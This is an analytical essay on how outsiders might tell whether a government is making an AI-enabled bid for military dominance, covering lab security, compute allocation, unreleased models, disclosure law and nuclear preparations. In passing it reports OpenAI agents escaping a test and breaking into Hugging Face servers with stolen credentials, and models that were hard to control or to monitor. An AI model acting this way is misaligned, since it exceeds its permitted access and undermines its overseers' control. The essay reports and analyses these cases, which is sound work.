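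The tighter security followed the incident, as one would expect if the aim was to prevent theft, but the measures do not quite fit what happened. Distilling a model takes only an account and a great many questions, so fingerprint readers would not have stopped DeepSeek. It seems more likely that the shock drew the company's attention to weaknesses of every kind than that distillation was a pretext, though a suspicious analyst might conclude otherwise.

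Complaints about distillation have since multiplied. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to send some 16 million queries to its Claude models. By September the American and Chinese governments were each accusing the other side of stealing AI capabilities, according to *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (The New Indian Express, 2026). China's internet regulator was meanwhile investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their own users' queries to Claude, according to InternetUA. Because such accusations are now so common, tighter security at a large developer in either country is almost useless by itself as a sign of a bid.

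Lax security may be the more informative observation. Five people familiar with OpenAI told Reuters that staff had been warning managers about it since before ChatGPT appeared in 2022 (*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, AsiaOne, 2026). They said that anyone with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many projects unrelated to their work. Some who complained came to think their managers cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security, keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted repositories, and does not keep its model weights in the shared one.

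If the employees are right, it is hard to believe a government had been running a bid inside OpenAI for years, since it would surely have insisted on tighter security. Their account fits a company in a hurry. It is weaker evidence about the future, because a government that decided on a bid tomorrow would start by fixing these security problems.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. To an outsider this looked like a clampdown, but it was unclear what the company was clamping down on.

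In July, OpenAI revealed an accident in which a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI asked METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

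A week after the first report, the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. OpenAI replied the next day that it had dismissed them for a "breach of trust" after an investigation found that they had violated clear policies. It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", in the words of an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specifics.

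The researchers' account is more detailed. Korbak said the company had objected, in conversation but not in writing, to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Wang said she was told she had been dismissed for opening an executive's email. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the executive had shared the account with her for recruiting, that she had asked IT to remove it, and that she reported the mistake within minutes of clicking on a sensitive message. Balesni had been negotiating with other companies over commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to inspection, and says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes the company dismissed the three of them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

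They also deny leaking to The Information, a news site that reported on 1 September that a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model might make it harder to monitor.

More detail from one side does not make that side right. People who had broken the rules would also want to explain themselves, and an employer may have legal reasons to say little. Both accounts could also be partly true, since OpenAI may have found real breaches and punished them more harshly because the three were inconvenient. Korbak and colleagues say that the company was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while they worked on it, so much depends on what the written rules were on the day of each alleged breach. Outsiders don't have that information, and they don't know whether OpenAI kept other employees who had done the same things but had not pressed it about safety.

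A chronology of the kind Grabo favoured is useful here, because outsiders learned of some important events late:

| Event in 2026 | When it happened | When outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moves a quarter of its production engineers to security | August | 4 November |
| METR publishes its report on the Hugging Face break-in | Late August | At once |
| The Information reports on the Astra technique | 1 September | At once |
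| OpenAI finds a hidden recorder in a conference room | 30 September | 13 October |
| The dismissals become public | By 1 October | 1 October |
| The FBI arrests an OpenAI engineer over the recorder | 9 October | 13 October |

ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reported that the recorder was hidden in toilet paper behind a television, and that prosecutors charged one of the company's own engineers with planting it. No public evidence connects it to the three researchers. But for nearly two weeks, anyone trying to explain why OpenAI had suddenly become strict about information did not know that the company had just found a bug in its offices.

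The order of events also rules out the recorder as the cause of the engineers' transfer, even though news of the recorder came in October and news of the transfer in November. OpenAI moved the engineers in August, according to one of Reuters' sources, and believes the recorder had been in place for only a few days when it was found. The break-in at Hugging Face, along with years of complaints, is a more plausible cause of the transfer.

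The dismissals also had a precedent from two years earlier, when there was much less reason to suspect a government programme. In 2024 OpenAI dismissed two other researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, as The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* recounts. Aschenbrenner later said that the supposed leak was a brainstorming document shared with outside researchers, and that the company had treated it as grounds for dismissal because he had written a memo warning about poor security.

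The first reports were also consistent with a bid for dominance. A laboratory that had joined a secret state project would want to remove employees who talked regularly to outside auditors, and it might well describe this as a matter of trust. On 1 October an outsider could not have ruled out a bid. It became slightly less likely the following week, when three people with recent knowledge of OpenAI's most advanced models argued with the company in public and posted a four-page letter describing their work. If that work had been classified, they would have risked prosecution.

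The letter also gives a reason to watch independent evaluators' access to OpenAI. On 12 September Sam Altman had publicly promised them continuing access similar to an employee's, and the researchers fear that the company will use their dismissal as an excuse to withdraw it. OpenAI has publicly described the confidentiality and publication terms it already sets for outside testers, so some secrecy is compatible with real scrutiny. If evaluators get the promised access and can publish unwelcome findings, OpenAI's explanation will look better and a hidden bid less plausible. If the company shuts them out, retaliation will look more likely, but so will a simple wish to avoid embarrassment over the next accident.

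## Does keeping computing power and the best models in-house point to a bid?

Internal deployment, the use of an AI model inside the organisation that built it, before or instead of public release, is weak evidence of a bid on its own, because the leading laboratories already use unreleased models heavily and have commercial reasons to do so. A government bidding for dominance would probably want to limit sales of its strongest model, not just keep its methods secret, because rivals could use the model to catch up. It would also want to use the chips that serve customers for research instead.

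### How a laboratory divides its computing power

A laboratory needs chips to train models, run experiments, and run models for its own staff and customers. Outsiders know only roughly how laboratories divide their chips among these uses. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 for research and training and about half for customers.

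The research share was higher in 2024, when OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development, out of a reported cloud bill of $6.8 billion. Epoch AI estimates that about a tenth of the $5 billion went to the final training runs that produced released models. The rest paid for trial runs, synthetic data (AI-generated training material) and other research.

Anthropic keeps most of its computing power for itself. Its computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, and less than a third of that went to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*).

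AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* describes a scenario in which the leading AI company hands its research over to AI. The company uses 35 per cent of its computing power for experiments and about 20 per cent each for synthetic data, training runs and serving customers. Running the AIs that do the research takes only 5 to 10 per cent.

| | Share serving customers |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About a quarter |
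| OpenAI, 2025 | About half |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Less than a third |
| AI 2027's company automating its research | About a fifth |

On these figures, Anthropic, a company about to sell its shares to the public, already had a split closer to the scenario's than to OpenAI's even one. A low share for customers is therefore weak evidence of a bid.

A rising share of computing power for customers is not very reassuring either, because a fast-growing laboratory could start a bid without taking any chips away from them. The share of OpenAI's cloud bill that went to research fell from about three-quarters to half in a year, but the bill grew to $16.3 billion, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). So its spending on research computing still rose by more than half.

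### Why research draws chips inward

A laboratory that automates its research needs chips to test the extra ideas its AI researchers produce. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

Labour here includes work done by AI. If AI quadruples labour and research computing also quadruples, progress becomes four times as fast. If the laboratory gets no more chips, progress becomes only about 2.1 times as fast, because ideas have to wait for testing. In that case, the model also implies that each extra research chip is worth about 2.1 times as much as before, so the laboratory has more reason to take chips away from customers.

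A company would keep computing power and its best models in-house to beat its competitors, whether or not a government was involved. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's research had sped up over the previous year, and that AI accounted for 80 per cent of the acceleration. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, after allowing for the growth in research computing. On either estimate, Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to put more chips into research.

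The normal training cycle also shifts computing power to internal use. A company preparing a new model needs chips for experiments, training and safety tests, and may limit customers' access until it has finished. Once it releases the model, it needs chips to serve users. If the computing power never shifts back to customers, a bid becomes more plausible, but an analyst has to wait to find out.

Waiting is a disadvantage when AI improves quickly. METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In November, METR reported that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would more than triple during a six-month wait.

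### Unreleased models in late 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than those they sell, according to an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). The sources said these models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed the models could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only and whether to train new ones at all.

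A foreign government could easily find this alarming, but some gap between internal and public models is normal when progress is this fast. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a company that tests each model for three months before release will usually have an internal model with a time horizon about 1.8 times that of its public one. The gap that Mills describes may be larger, though the report gives no figure.

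Other details fit safety caution or commerce better than a bid. Employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety, which suggests that commercial pressure favoured release. The companies have also shown off what their unreleased models can do, which a government trying to conceal its lead would have had good reason to avoid. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

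Safety caution explains why a company would not sell a model, but not why it would keep using the model itself. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. An analyst should therefore check whether the company also restricts its own use.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that the company paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. On 7 August, OpenAI found early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and confined it to more secure research systems. Over the next week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent in the training work that OpenAI analysed.

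Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also slowing Astra's release. By 1 September it was promising a broad release soon, with the model's strongest hacking abilities limited at first to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI gave a reason for the delay, accepted limits on its own work and then moved towards release, all of which fits safety caution well.

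Anthropic's "Model 2" is more ambiguous. In August the company disclosed that its staff used the model heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and that it had no plans to release it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release. Model 2 was noticeably better at many internal tasks, but the improvement was smaller than the one Anthropic had achieved earlier in the year. A company might reasonably decide that such a model was not worth turning into a product, though this commercial explanation would have been weaker if the improvement had been much larger.

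Some of Mills's sources favour keeping the most capable models inside the companies and selling only products built on them. If laboratories adopted this as a safety policy, withholding a model would become much weaker evidence of a bid. Suppose, using invented figures, that a laboratory would withhold its best model for over a year in 80 per cent of bids but only 10 per cent of innocent cases. The likelihood ratio would be 8, so seeing a model withheld that long would raise the probability of a bid from 2 per cent to 14 per cent. If the policy raised the innocent figure to 60 per cent, the same observation would raise the probability only to 2.6 per cent.

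### How much of the research does AI do?

Anthropic has begun to publish estimates of how far AI is building its own successors. It based them on about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026. Claude investigated how the company carried out each task, and a separate Claude model graded how much of the work AI did. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Claude was leading about 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development by August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, though it did none of the work entirely without people.

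Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's code contributions in September, according to the company's securities filing. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that AI-driven research used about 12 per cent of the company's research computing in one week of July. An analyst could describe Anthropic's research as almost automatic or say that automation had barely begun, depending on which figure they chose.

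Google DeepMind's statements are harder still to interpret. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But in an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. Outsiders cannot tell whether something changed within weeks or Kavukcuoglu was using the term loosely.

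Even an accurate measure would not reveal the purpose of the research, because companies openly pursue automated research as a business goal. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's share prospectus to mean that self-improving AI is the core of its business plan and that the company will lose to its rivals without it. Any successful laboratory is therefore likely to have a high share of AI-led research.

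As with DeepSeek's papers, an abrupt stop would be more informative, particularly if Anthropic's figures were approaching full automation.

### What can outsiders see of a data centre?

Satellite images show a data centre's buildings, power connections and cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the size of the cooling plant indicates roughly how much computing the site can support. Analysts can compare this estimate with planning documents, chip sales and companies' statements.

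The resulting estimates are useful but imprecise. OpenAI disclosed that it used about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that this is equivalent to 1.74 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, with a 90 per cent range from 1.25 million to 2.19 million. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud spending gives 1.64 million. The evidence for Anthropic conflicts. A leaked OpenAI memo implies that Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's electrical capacity, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 per cent as much on cloud computing that year.

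Laboratories inside larger companies are harder to assess because outsiders don't know how the parent company divides its chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind has between 1 million and 2.5 million H100 equivalents. A secret project using half a million could easily fit within that uncertainty. Epoch AI also estimates that a million would be enough for dozens of simultaneous training runs on the scale of GPT-4, a leading model of 2023.

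A satellite cannot distinguish chips doing research from chips serving customers. Meter readings might help a little, since customers' demand rises and falls during the day, but a company can fill the quiet hours with research. When OpenAI cut its use of Astra, it gave other models 17.2 per cent more chips. By the company's figures, total use in the training work it analysed fell by only about 2 per cent, so an observer measuring the buildings' heat would probably not have noticed the change.

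Chip purchases show who owns the chips, but not necessarily who uses them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. A SpaceX filing quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) shows that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for capacity at two data centres, one of which SpaceX was also using to train its Grok 5 model. The contract runs to May 2029, but either side can end it with 90 days' notice. SpaceX could therefore take back this computing power within three months without moving any chips.

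Watching only the best-known laboratories would also miss most of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped developers had access to less than half of it at the end of 2025. A government with enough legal power or money could assemble a project from the rest. Satellites and purchase records cannot show what the chips are being used for, though agreed inspections might.

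### Customer limits, prices and gaps between releases

Customers notice quickly when a laboratory limits their use or raises its prices. A laboratory would likely do both if it were moving chips into a secret project, but also if it had too many customers. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), the industry was not buying enough computing power to meet demand in April 2026, even though the largest cloud companies expected to spend nearly $700 billion that year.

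A price rise is particularly weak evidence of a bid, because it lets the company earn more from each chip it still uses to serve customers. Refusing to sell capacity at any price would be stranger, especially if the company had just opened a large data centre and had not eased its customers' usage limits.

Gaps between releases are easy to measure but hard to interpret, because outsiders seldom know when a model was ready. OpenAI reported that the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from around $160 in July 2026 to roughly $600 by late August. Willison guessed that the increase began when staff gained access to Astra. Using spending to detect internal deployment is clever, but it depended on OpenAI publishing the figures.

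The Chinese developer Moonshot may soon provide an example of a misleading gap between releases. Chinese laboratories have used Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, so they did not have to import the chips. Since 19 November 2026 an American rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. That month The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this overseas access entirely.

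If Moonshot's forecast is right, American policy would leave its next major model unfinished nine months after its last major release. An analyst used to a major release about every six months might begin to suspect, wrongly, that the company was holding back a powerful model for the Chinese government.

If a shortage is the explanation, an analyst should see other Chinese companies that rely on overseas chips slow down too, and Moonshot struggle to serve its existing customers. A long gap at a company with plenty of domestic chips would need a different explanation. These checks are not conclusive, because a government could use a real shortage as cover for a bid, and the unnamed sources may have had reasons to exaggerate the damage.

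### What must companies disclose about internal use?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is one of the few laws that deal directly with internal deployment. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Developers must also send summaries of their assessments of those risks to the state's emergency services office, normally every three months.

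These summaries could help Californian officials notice a company relying on a much stronger model than the one it sells. They would help a foreign analyst less, because the law exempts the summaries from public records requests. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so a company working on an American bid might have little to report about the most important part of that work.

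The European Union's rules depend more on a model reaching the market. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to tell its AI Office how they have used their most powerful models, including to develop other models. They normally submit this report by the time they put the model on the European market, so they may never report on a model they keep in-house. The introductory text of the AI Act also says that the duties on general-purpose models should not apply to some purely internal uses.

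Voluntary disclosure can go further. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations access comparable to what its internal risk assessment teams have. They would monitor AI-led research and how computing power is divided, among other things. But a company can withdraw a voluntary promise, and a government can classify the relevant work.

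### Giving up revenue

A company's accounts may be a more useful sign of a bid than its release dates, because a company that used most of its computing power for a bid would eventually lose customers. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. The company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure that quarter, and that spending is growing about fourfold a year, according to Josh You of Epoch AI in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

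Anthropic could survive without customers for a while, since it had about $131 billion. If it stopped selling its models and its computing costs kept growing at the same rate, this money would cover those costs for about 15 months, not counting salaries and other expenses. It would then need new investors or a government to pay. An analyst could look for a large new contract, though American securities rules allow companies to leave classified information out of their filings.

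This sign would be weaker for China. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that the country's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they have less revenue to give up. It would also be weaker for Google, whose advertising business could hide the loss.

A bidder could also keep selling last year's model while using a much better one itself, and lose customers gradually as competitors overtook it. But a company might do the same because it expected to earn more from using the better model than from selling it. In that case, it should eventually bring in money from other products, such as new drugs or software, and it would want its investors to know about the plan.

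The sign would therefore be most telling if a company known to have a better model, and enough chips to serve it, lost a lot of revenue for much longer than a normal training cycle. The company would have reported no dangerous test result, accident or technical failure, and its data centres would still be running at full power. Commercial competition and safety caution would be poor explanations for this. A crash programme would explain it about as well as a bid for dominance, because a frightened government would want the same chips.

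## Which signs would be hard to explain innocently?

A frightened government would build powerful AI in much the same way as an ambitious one, so state control, secrecy and in-house computing do little to distinguish them. The two should differ more in how they use the AI. To dominate a nuclear power, a state would have to stop it from retaliating, so an analyst can work out what preparations that would require.

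### Blunting a rival's retaliation

The three routes that Winter-Levy and Lalwani considered suggest the first things to watch for. An attacker would want satellites and underwater drones that can follow submarines, access to the rival's command networks, and large numbers of interceptors.

Pimpale adds that an attacker would have to prevent the rival from firing back as soon as it detected the attack, and overcome its own leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons. It would want missiles that arrive before anyone can respond, such as submarine-launched missiles on low trajectories, which could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes. It would also want small, very accurate warheads, which Pimpale thinks could cut the deaths from such an attack from millions to tens of thousands and so might make leaders less reluctant.

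The political scientist James Fearon, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), also doubts that AI could prevent retaliation. He points out that the other side could retaliate without missiles, by smuggling small bombs into the attacker's cities or sending them into its harbours by underwater drone. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile defence would stop.

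An analyst can also infer from these countermeasures what else a bidder would need. A government serious about escaping retaliation would have to guard its ports and borders against nuclear weapons as well as build a missile shield. Fear of terrorism would explain some of that effort, but probably not a very large programme started at the same time as the shield.

Most of these preparations have ordinary military explanations. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the navy was never able to destroy them all. American policy has also long favoured "damage limitation", the ability to destroy some of an enemy's nuclear weapons so that fewer would reach American cities. A government with that policy will hunt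 for submarines and mobile launchers whether or not it seeks dominance.

An attempt to find all of a rival's submarines is a better sign of a bid for dominance than the amount of effort spent looking for them. A navy that wants to limit damage benefits from every submarine it can find, while a state seeking dominance gains little until it can find nearly all of them at once. Some patrol close to the rival's coast, where the rival could sabotage any sensors. Accepting that risk to find the last few submarines would be harder to explain innocently. This is only a difference of degree, since any navy would like to find as many as it can.

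Access to command networks is an ambiguous sign because spies routinely break into military networks to read them, and an intruder who can read a network may also be able to disable it. Disabling it would only buy time, because a country may still be able to retaliate without its leaders. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate if a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system, known as Perimeter, to retaliate automatically if its leaders were dead. Fearon notes that an attacker would therefore have to follow up by destroying the weapons or overthrowing the government. An intrusion is more alarming if the intruder's missile forces are preparing for a strike that depends on it.

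Winter-Levy points out that some of these preparations would be much easier to see than others. A rival would notice large numbers of new sensors in the ocean, but might not notice an AI system that had learned to find mobile launchers in pictures the government was already collecting.

New weapons also need factories. Fearon argues that even a brilliant AI design has to pass through engineering, production and training, with thousands of small decisions on the way. These steps take time, which gives outsiders their best chance of seeing a weapon before anyone can use it, though automation might shorten them. A larger munitions industry is poor evidence by itself, because governments also expand production for conventional wars. Analysts need to know what the factories are making and whether anyone would need so much of it for another purpose.

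Military spending may also help distinguish a crash programme from a bid for dominance, which few signs at AI laboratories can do. A government frightened of a rival's AI would want to protect its own ability to retaliate, so it might build more submarines, disperse its launchers, add decoys, or let junior commanders fire if they lost contact with the capital. A government seeking dominance would put more of its effort into removing the rival's ability to retaliate.

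In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI must never replace human judgement in launching nuclear weapons (Shanahan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*). If either country abandoned that commitment so that it could retaliate automatically, it would look more like a state afraid of a surprise attack than one planning its own. The distinction isn't clean, because a frightened government may want to destroy enemy missiles before they are launched, and a state bidding for dominance would want to protect its own missiles.

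### Golden Dome

Golden Dome, the missile defence that the United States is now planning, shows how hard such programmes are to interpret. In a January 2025 executive order, President Trump called for a defence against every kind of missile attack "from peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries". Russia and China are the obvious peers, and a defence that worked as ordered would take away their ability to retaliate with missiles.

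The Pentagon has since described a narrower goal. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in September 2026 that its priority was defending against an attack by a rogue state or a "coercive decapitation", meaning a surprise attack on the country's leaders. The first stage, due by 2028, would connect existing defences. The second, due by 2035, would add new technology such as directed-energy weapons. Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that carrying out Trump's order in full would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years.

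The most contentious part of Golden Dome is a fleet of satellites that would ram missiles while their engines were still burning, as the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) explains. The fleet could require thousands of satellites, and Scoles notes in *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* that it does not yet exist. Twelve contractors have passed ground tests, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027.

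The shield's funding is also uncertain. In November a Republican-led Senate committee slashed the administration's $17 billion request in its draft bill (Lawrence, 2026, *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*). A government relying on the shield for a bid for dominance would presumably have fought harder for the money, although an American president cannot order Congress to provide it.

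All this fits the Pentagon's explanation better than it fits a bid for dominance, but it would not wholly reassure a Russian analyst. A defence that could stop a few dozen missiles would be useless against Russia's entire arsenal, yet it might stop the few that survived an American first strike, and Pimpale observes that a better defence lets that strike be less thorough. The analyst would therefore want to know whether the United States was also getting better at finding Russian submarines and launchers. Pimpale reports that the United States will launch the first of a new group of radar satellites in 2028, the year the first stage of Golden Dome is due. This deserves a closer look, but radar satellites also watch ships and tanks, and one satellite cannot keep track of a submarine.

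The Pentagon has also refused to brief the budget office on the design. It might be hiding a larger purpose, or it might equally want to avoid another embarrassing estimate, since Guetlein has repeatedly complained that outsiders misunderstand the programme.

### Hardening data centres

A bidder for dominance would expect its rivals to attack its data centres, and might bury them, surround them with air defences or spread the work over many sites. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend MAIM, under which states would threaten to sabotage one another's bids. They argue that if a state hardened its AI projects while ignoring demands for transparency and negotiation, even after its rivals had begun to escalate, others would have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions".

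But any state under threat of sabotage would protect the targets. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves think military hackers need little excuse to prepare attacks on AI data centres, and that such work is part of their job even when the stakes are low. If so, an innocent state has good reason to harden its data centres all the time. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues' volume, includes hardening and concealment among the ordinary ways to discourage an attack. The test is also somewhat circular, since the threat of sabotage helps produce the evidence that would justify the sabotage.

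Hendrycks and Khoja infer a bid from hardening only if the state also refuses transparency, but the refusal adds less evidence than it seems to. An inspector who learns where the computers are and how soldiers guard them also learns how to attack them, so a state that fears attack may both harden its sites and refuse inspection. The two signs together would be much stronger evidence if the state had also refused a form of inspection that would not reveal targets.

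Data centres have become ordinary military targets. In March 2026 Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. Six months later the Bahrain centres were still effectively offline, and Amazon had given up on recovering some customers' data in the Emirates (Haranas, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026). Iran said it was targeting the Bahrain site for supporting the American military's use of AI, according to The New York Sun's *Tech Companies Increasingly Targeted as Satellite Images Back Up Latest Claims* (2026). *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* (Hall, 2026) also reports attacks in Russia and Ukraine.

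Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the Emirates are now considering underground data centres. Hardly anyone suspects the Emirates of trying to dominate the world, so plans to build underground can have an innocent explanation.

The kind of hardening is more informative than whether a site is hardened at all. A company that had learned from the Gulf would defend against drones and keep copies of its customers' data elsewhere. Protection against a superpower's missiles would cost far more, and Hendrycks and Khoja note that the largest data centres are difficult to put underground because they give off so much heat. If a state paid to protect the machines doing automated AI research in this way but left the ones serving customers exposed, commerce would be a poor explanation, though a crash programme would have the same priorities.

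### Inspections, allies and orders

Refusing inspection is weak evidence of a bid for dominance when inspection would expose other secrets. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in Kreps and colleagues' volume, argue that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would need access to both military and economic secrets. A state may also refuse inspection because it is weaker than it pretends to be, as Saddam Hussein did.

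A refusal to be inspected is harder to explain innocently if the inspection would reveal almost nothing beyond what it is meant to check. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest verifying where chips are. A government whose large data centres are already visible from space would lose little by confirming that its chips are in them. If it refused and proposed no alternative, the best innocent explanation might be that it did not trust the inspectors' equipment.

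A state bidding for dominance might stop sharing its AI work with its allies, although there is no direct evidence on how it would treat them. If it wanted power over everyone, it would eventually have to exclude its allies too. Hendrycks and Khoja expect even allies to be gravely concerned if a state let AI conduct its own research, because a loss of control would endanger them as well. The state might therefore stop sharing before they could object. Fear of a foreign enemy explains secrecy towards allies less well than other secrecy, since allies can help with defence.

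Fear of leaks may explain a government's exclusion of its allies better than a bid for dominance does. In 1946 Congress ended atomic cooperation with Britain, America's partner in the Manhattan Project, a few months after British police arrested the physicist Alan Nunn May for passing secrets to the Soviet Union. The United States had a nuclear monopoly until 1949 and did not use it to subdue the Soviet Union, so an observer who had taken the break with Britain as a bid for dominance would probably have been wrong. The American restrictions on Anthropic's models in June 2026 shut out allies along with everyone else, but only for a few weeks. It would be harder to explain innocently if a government excluded its closest allies from AI for years while still building other weapons with them.

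A leader's private order to seek permanent superiority would be better evidence than any of this, because it would directly reveal the programme's purpose. Shapkin, the KGB general, preferred such documents to indicators for the same reason. But documents can also mislead, because governments plan for wars they do not intend to fight. In 1930 the American army and navy approved War Plan Red, for a war against the British Empire that would have included invading Canada. A document that gives somebody money, a deadline and authority to act is stronger evidence than a contingency plan. Outsiders could normally get such a document only by spying, and would then have to decide whether it was genuine.

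A government about to provoke its rivals would also prepare for their response. It might move officials out of the capital, store spare transformers and chips, or extend civil defence. The KGB's old catalogue was full of similar items, and any government that feared an attack would do the same. These preparations become strong evidence only if nobody has threatened the state and no crisis elsewhere explains them. Like the blood supplies near Ukraine, they take effort and make little sense unless somebody expects trouble soon.

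### How the signs compare

The ratings in the table are judgements based on the arguments above, because nobody has a record of bids to test them against. A sign is rated weak if at least one other explanation, including a crash programme, would account for it about as well as a bid would, and strong if none of the other explanations accounts for it well.

| Sign | Why a bid would produce it | Best innocent explanation | Visible from outside? | Diagnostic value |
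|---|---|---|---|---|
| State control of AI laboratories | The government needs to direct the research | Safety, or a crash programme | Mostly | Weak |
| Secrecy and tighter security | Rivals could copy or attack the project | Fear of theft | Partly | Weak |
| Computing power and best models kept in-house | Research needs the chips, and rivals could use the models | Faster commercial research | Partly | Weak |
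| Better tracking of submarines and mobile missiles | A disarming strike has to find them | Routine intelligence and damage limitation | Sensors yes, AI analysis no | Weak |
| Attempt to track nearly all of them at once | One surviving submarine could retaliate | An ambitious form of damage limitation | Partly, and late | Moderate |
| Limited missile defence | It could stop the survivors of a first strike | Defence against a small nuclear state | Yes | Weak |
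| Missile defence sized for a major power's arsenal | It would remove the threat of retaliation | A sincere wish for protection | Yes, but late | Moderate |
| Ability to disable a rival's command networks | It would delay retaliation | Espionage, or preparation for a war that others start | Rarely | Moderate |
| Mass production of weapons suited mainly to a disarming strike | AI designs are useless until somebody builds them | Fear that the rival will strike first | Yes, but late | Moderate |
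| Hardened data centres | Rivals may attack them | Rivals may attack them anyway | Mostly | Weak |
| Refusing an inspection that would cost little | It might expose the project | Distrust of the inspectors | Only if the offer is public | Moderate |
| Lasting exclusion of close allies | They might object or leak | Fear of leaks | Allies would know | Moderate |
| Preparing for retaliation when nobody has made a threat | The government expects its own actions to provoke one | A secret warning of attack | Partly, and very late | Strong |
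| A leader's order to seek permanent superiority | Somebody has to authorise the bid | A contingency plan or a forgery | Almost never | Strong |

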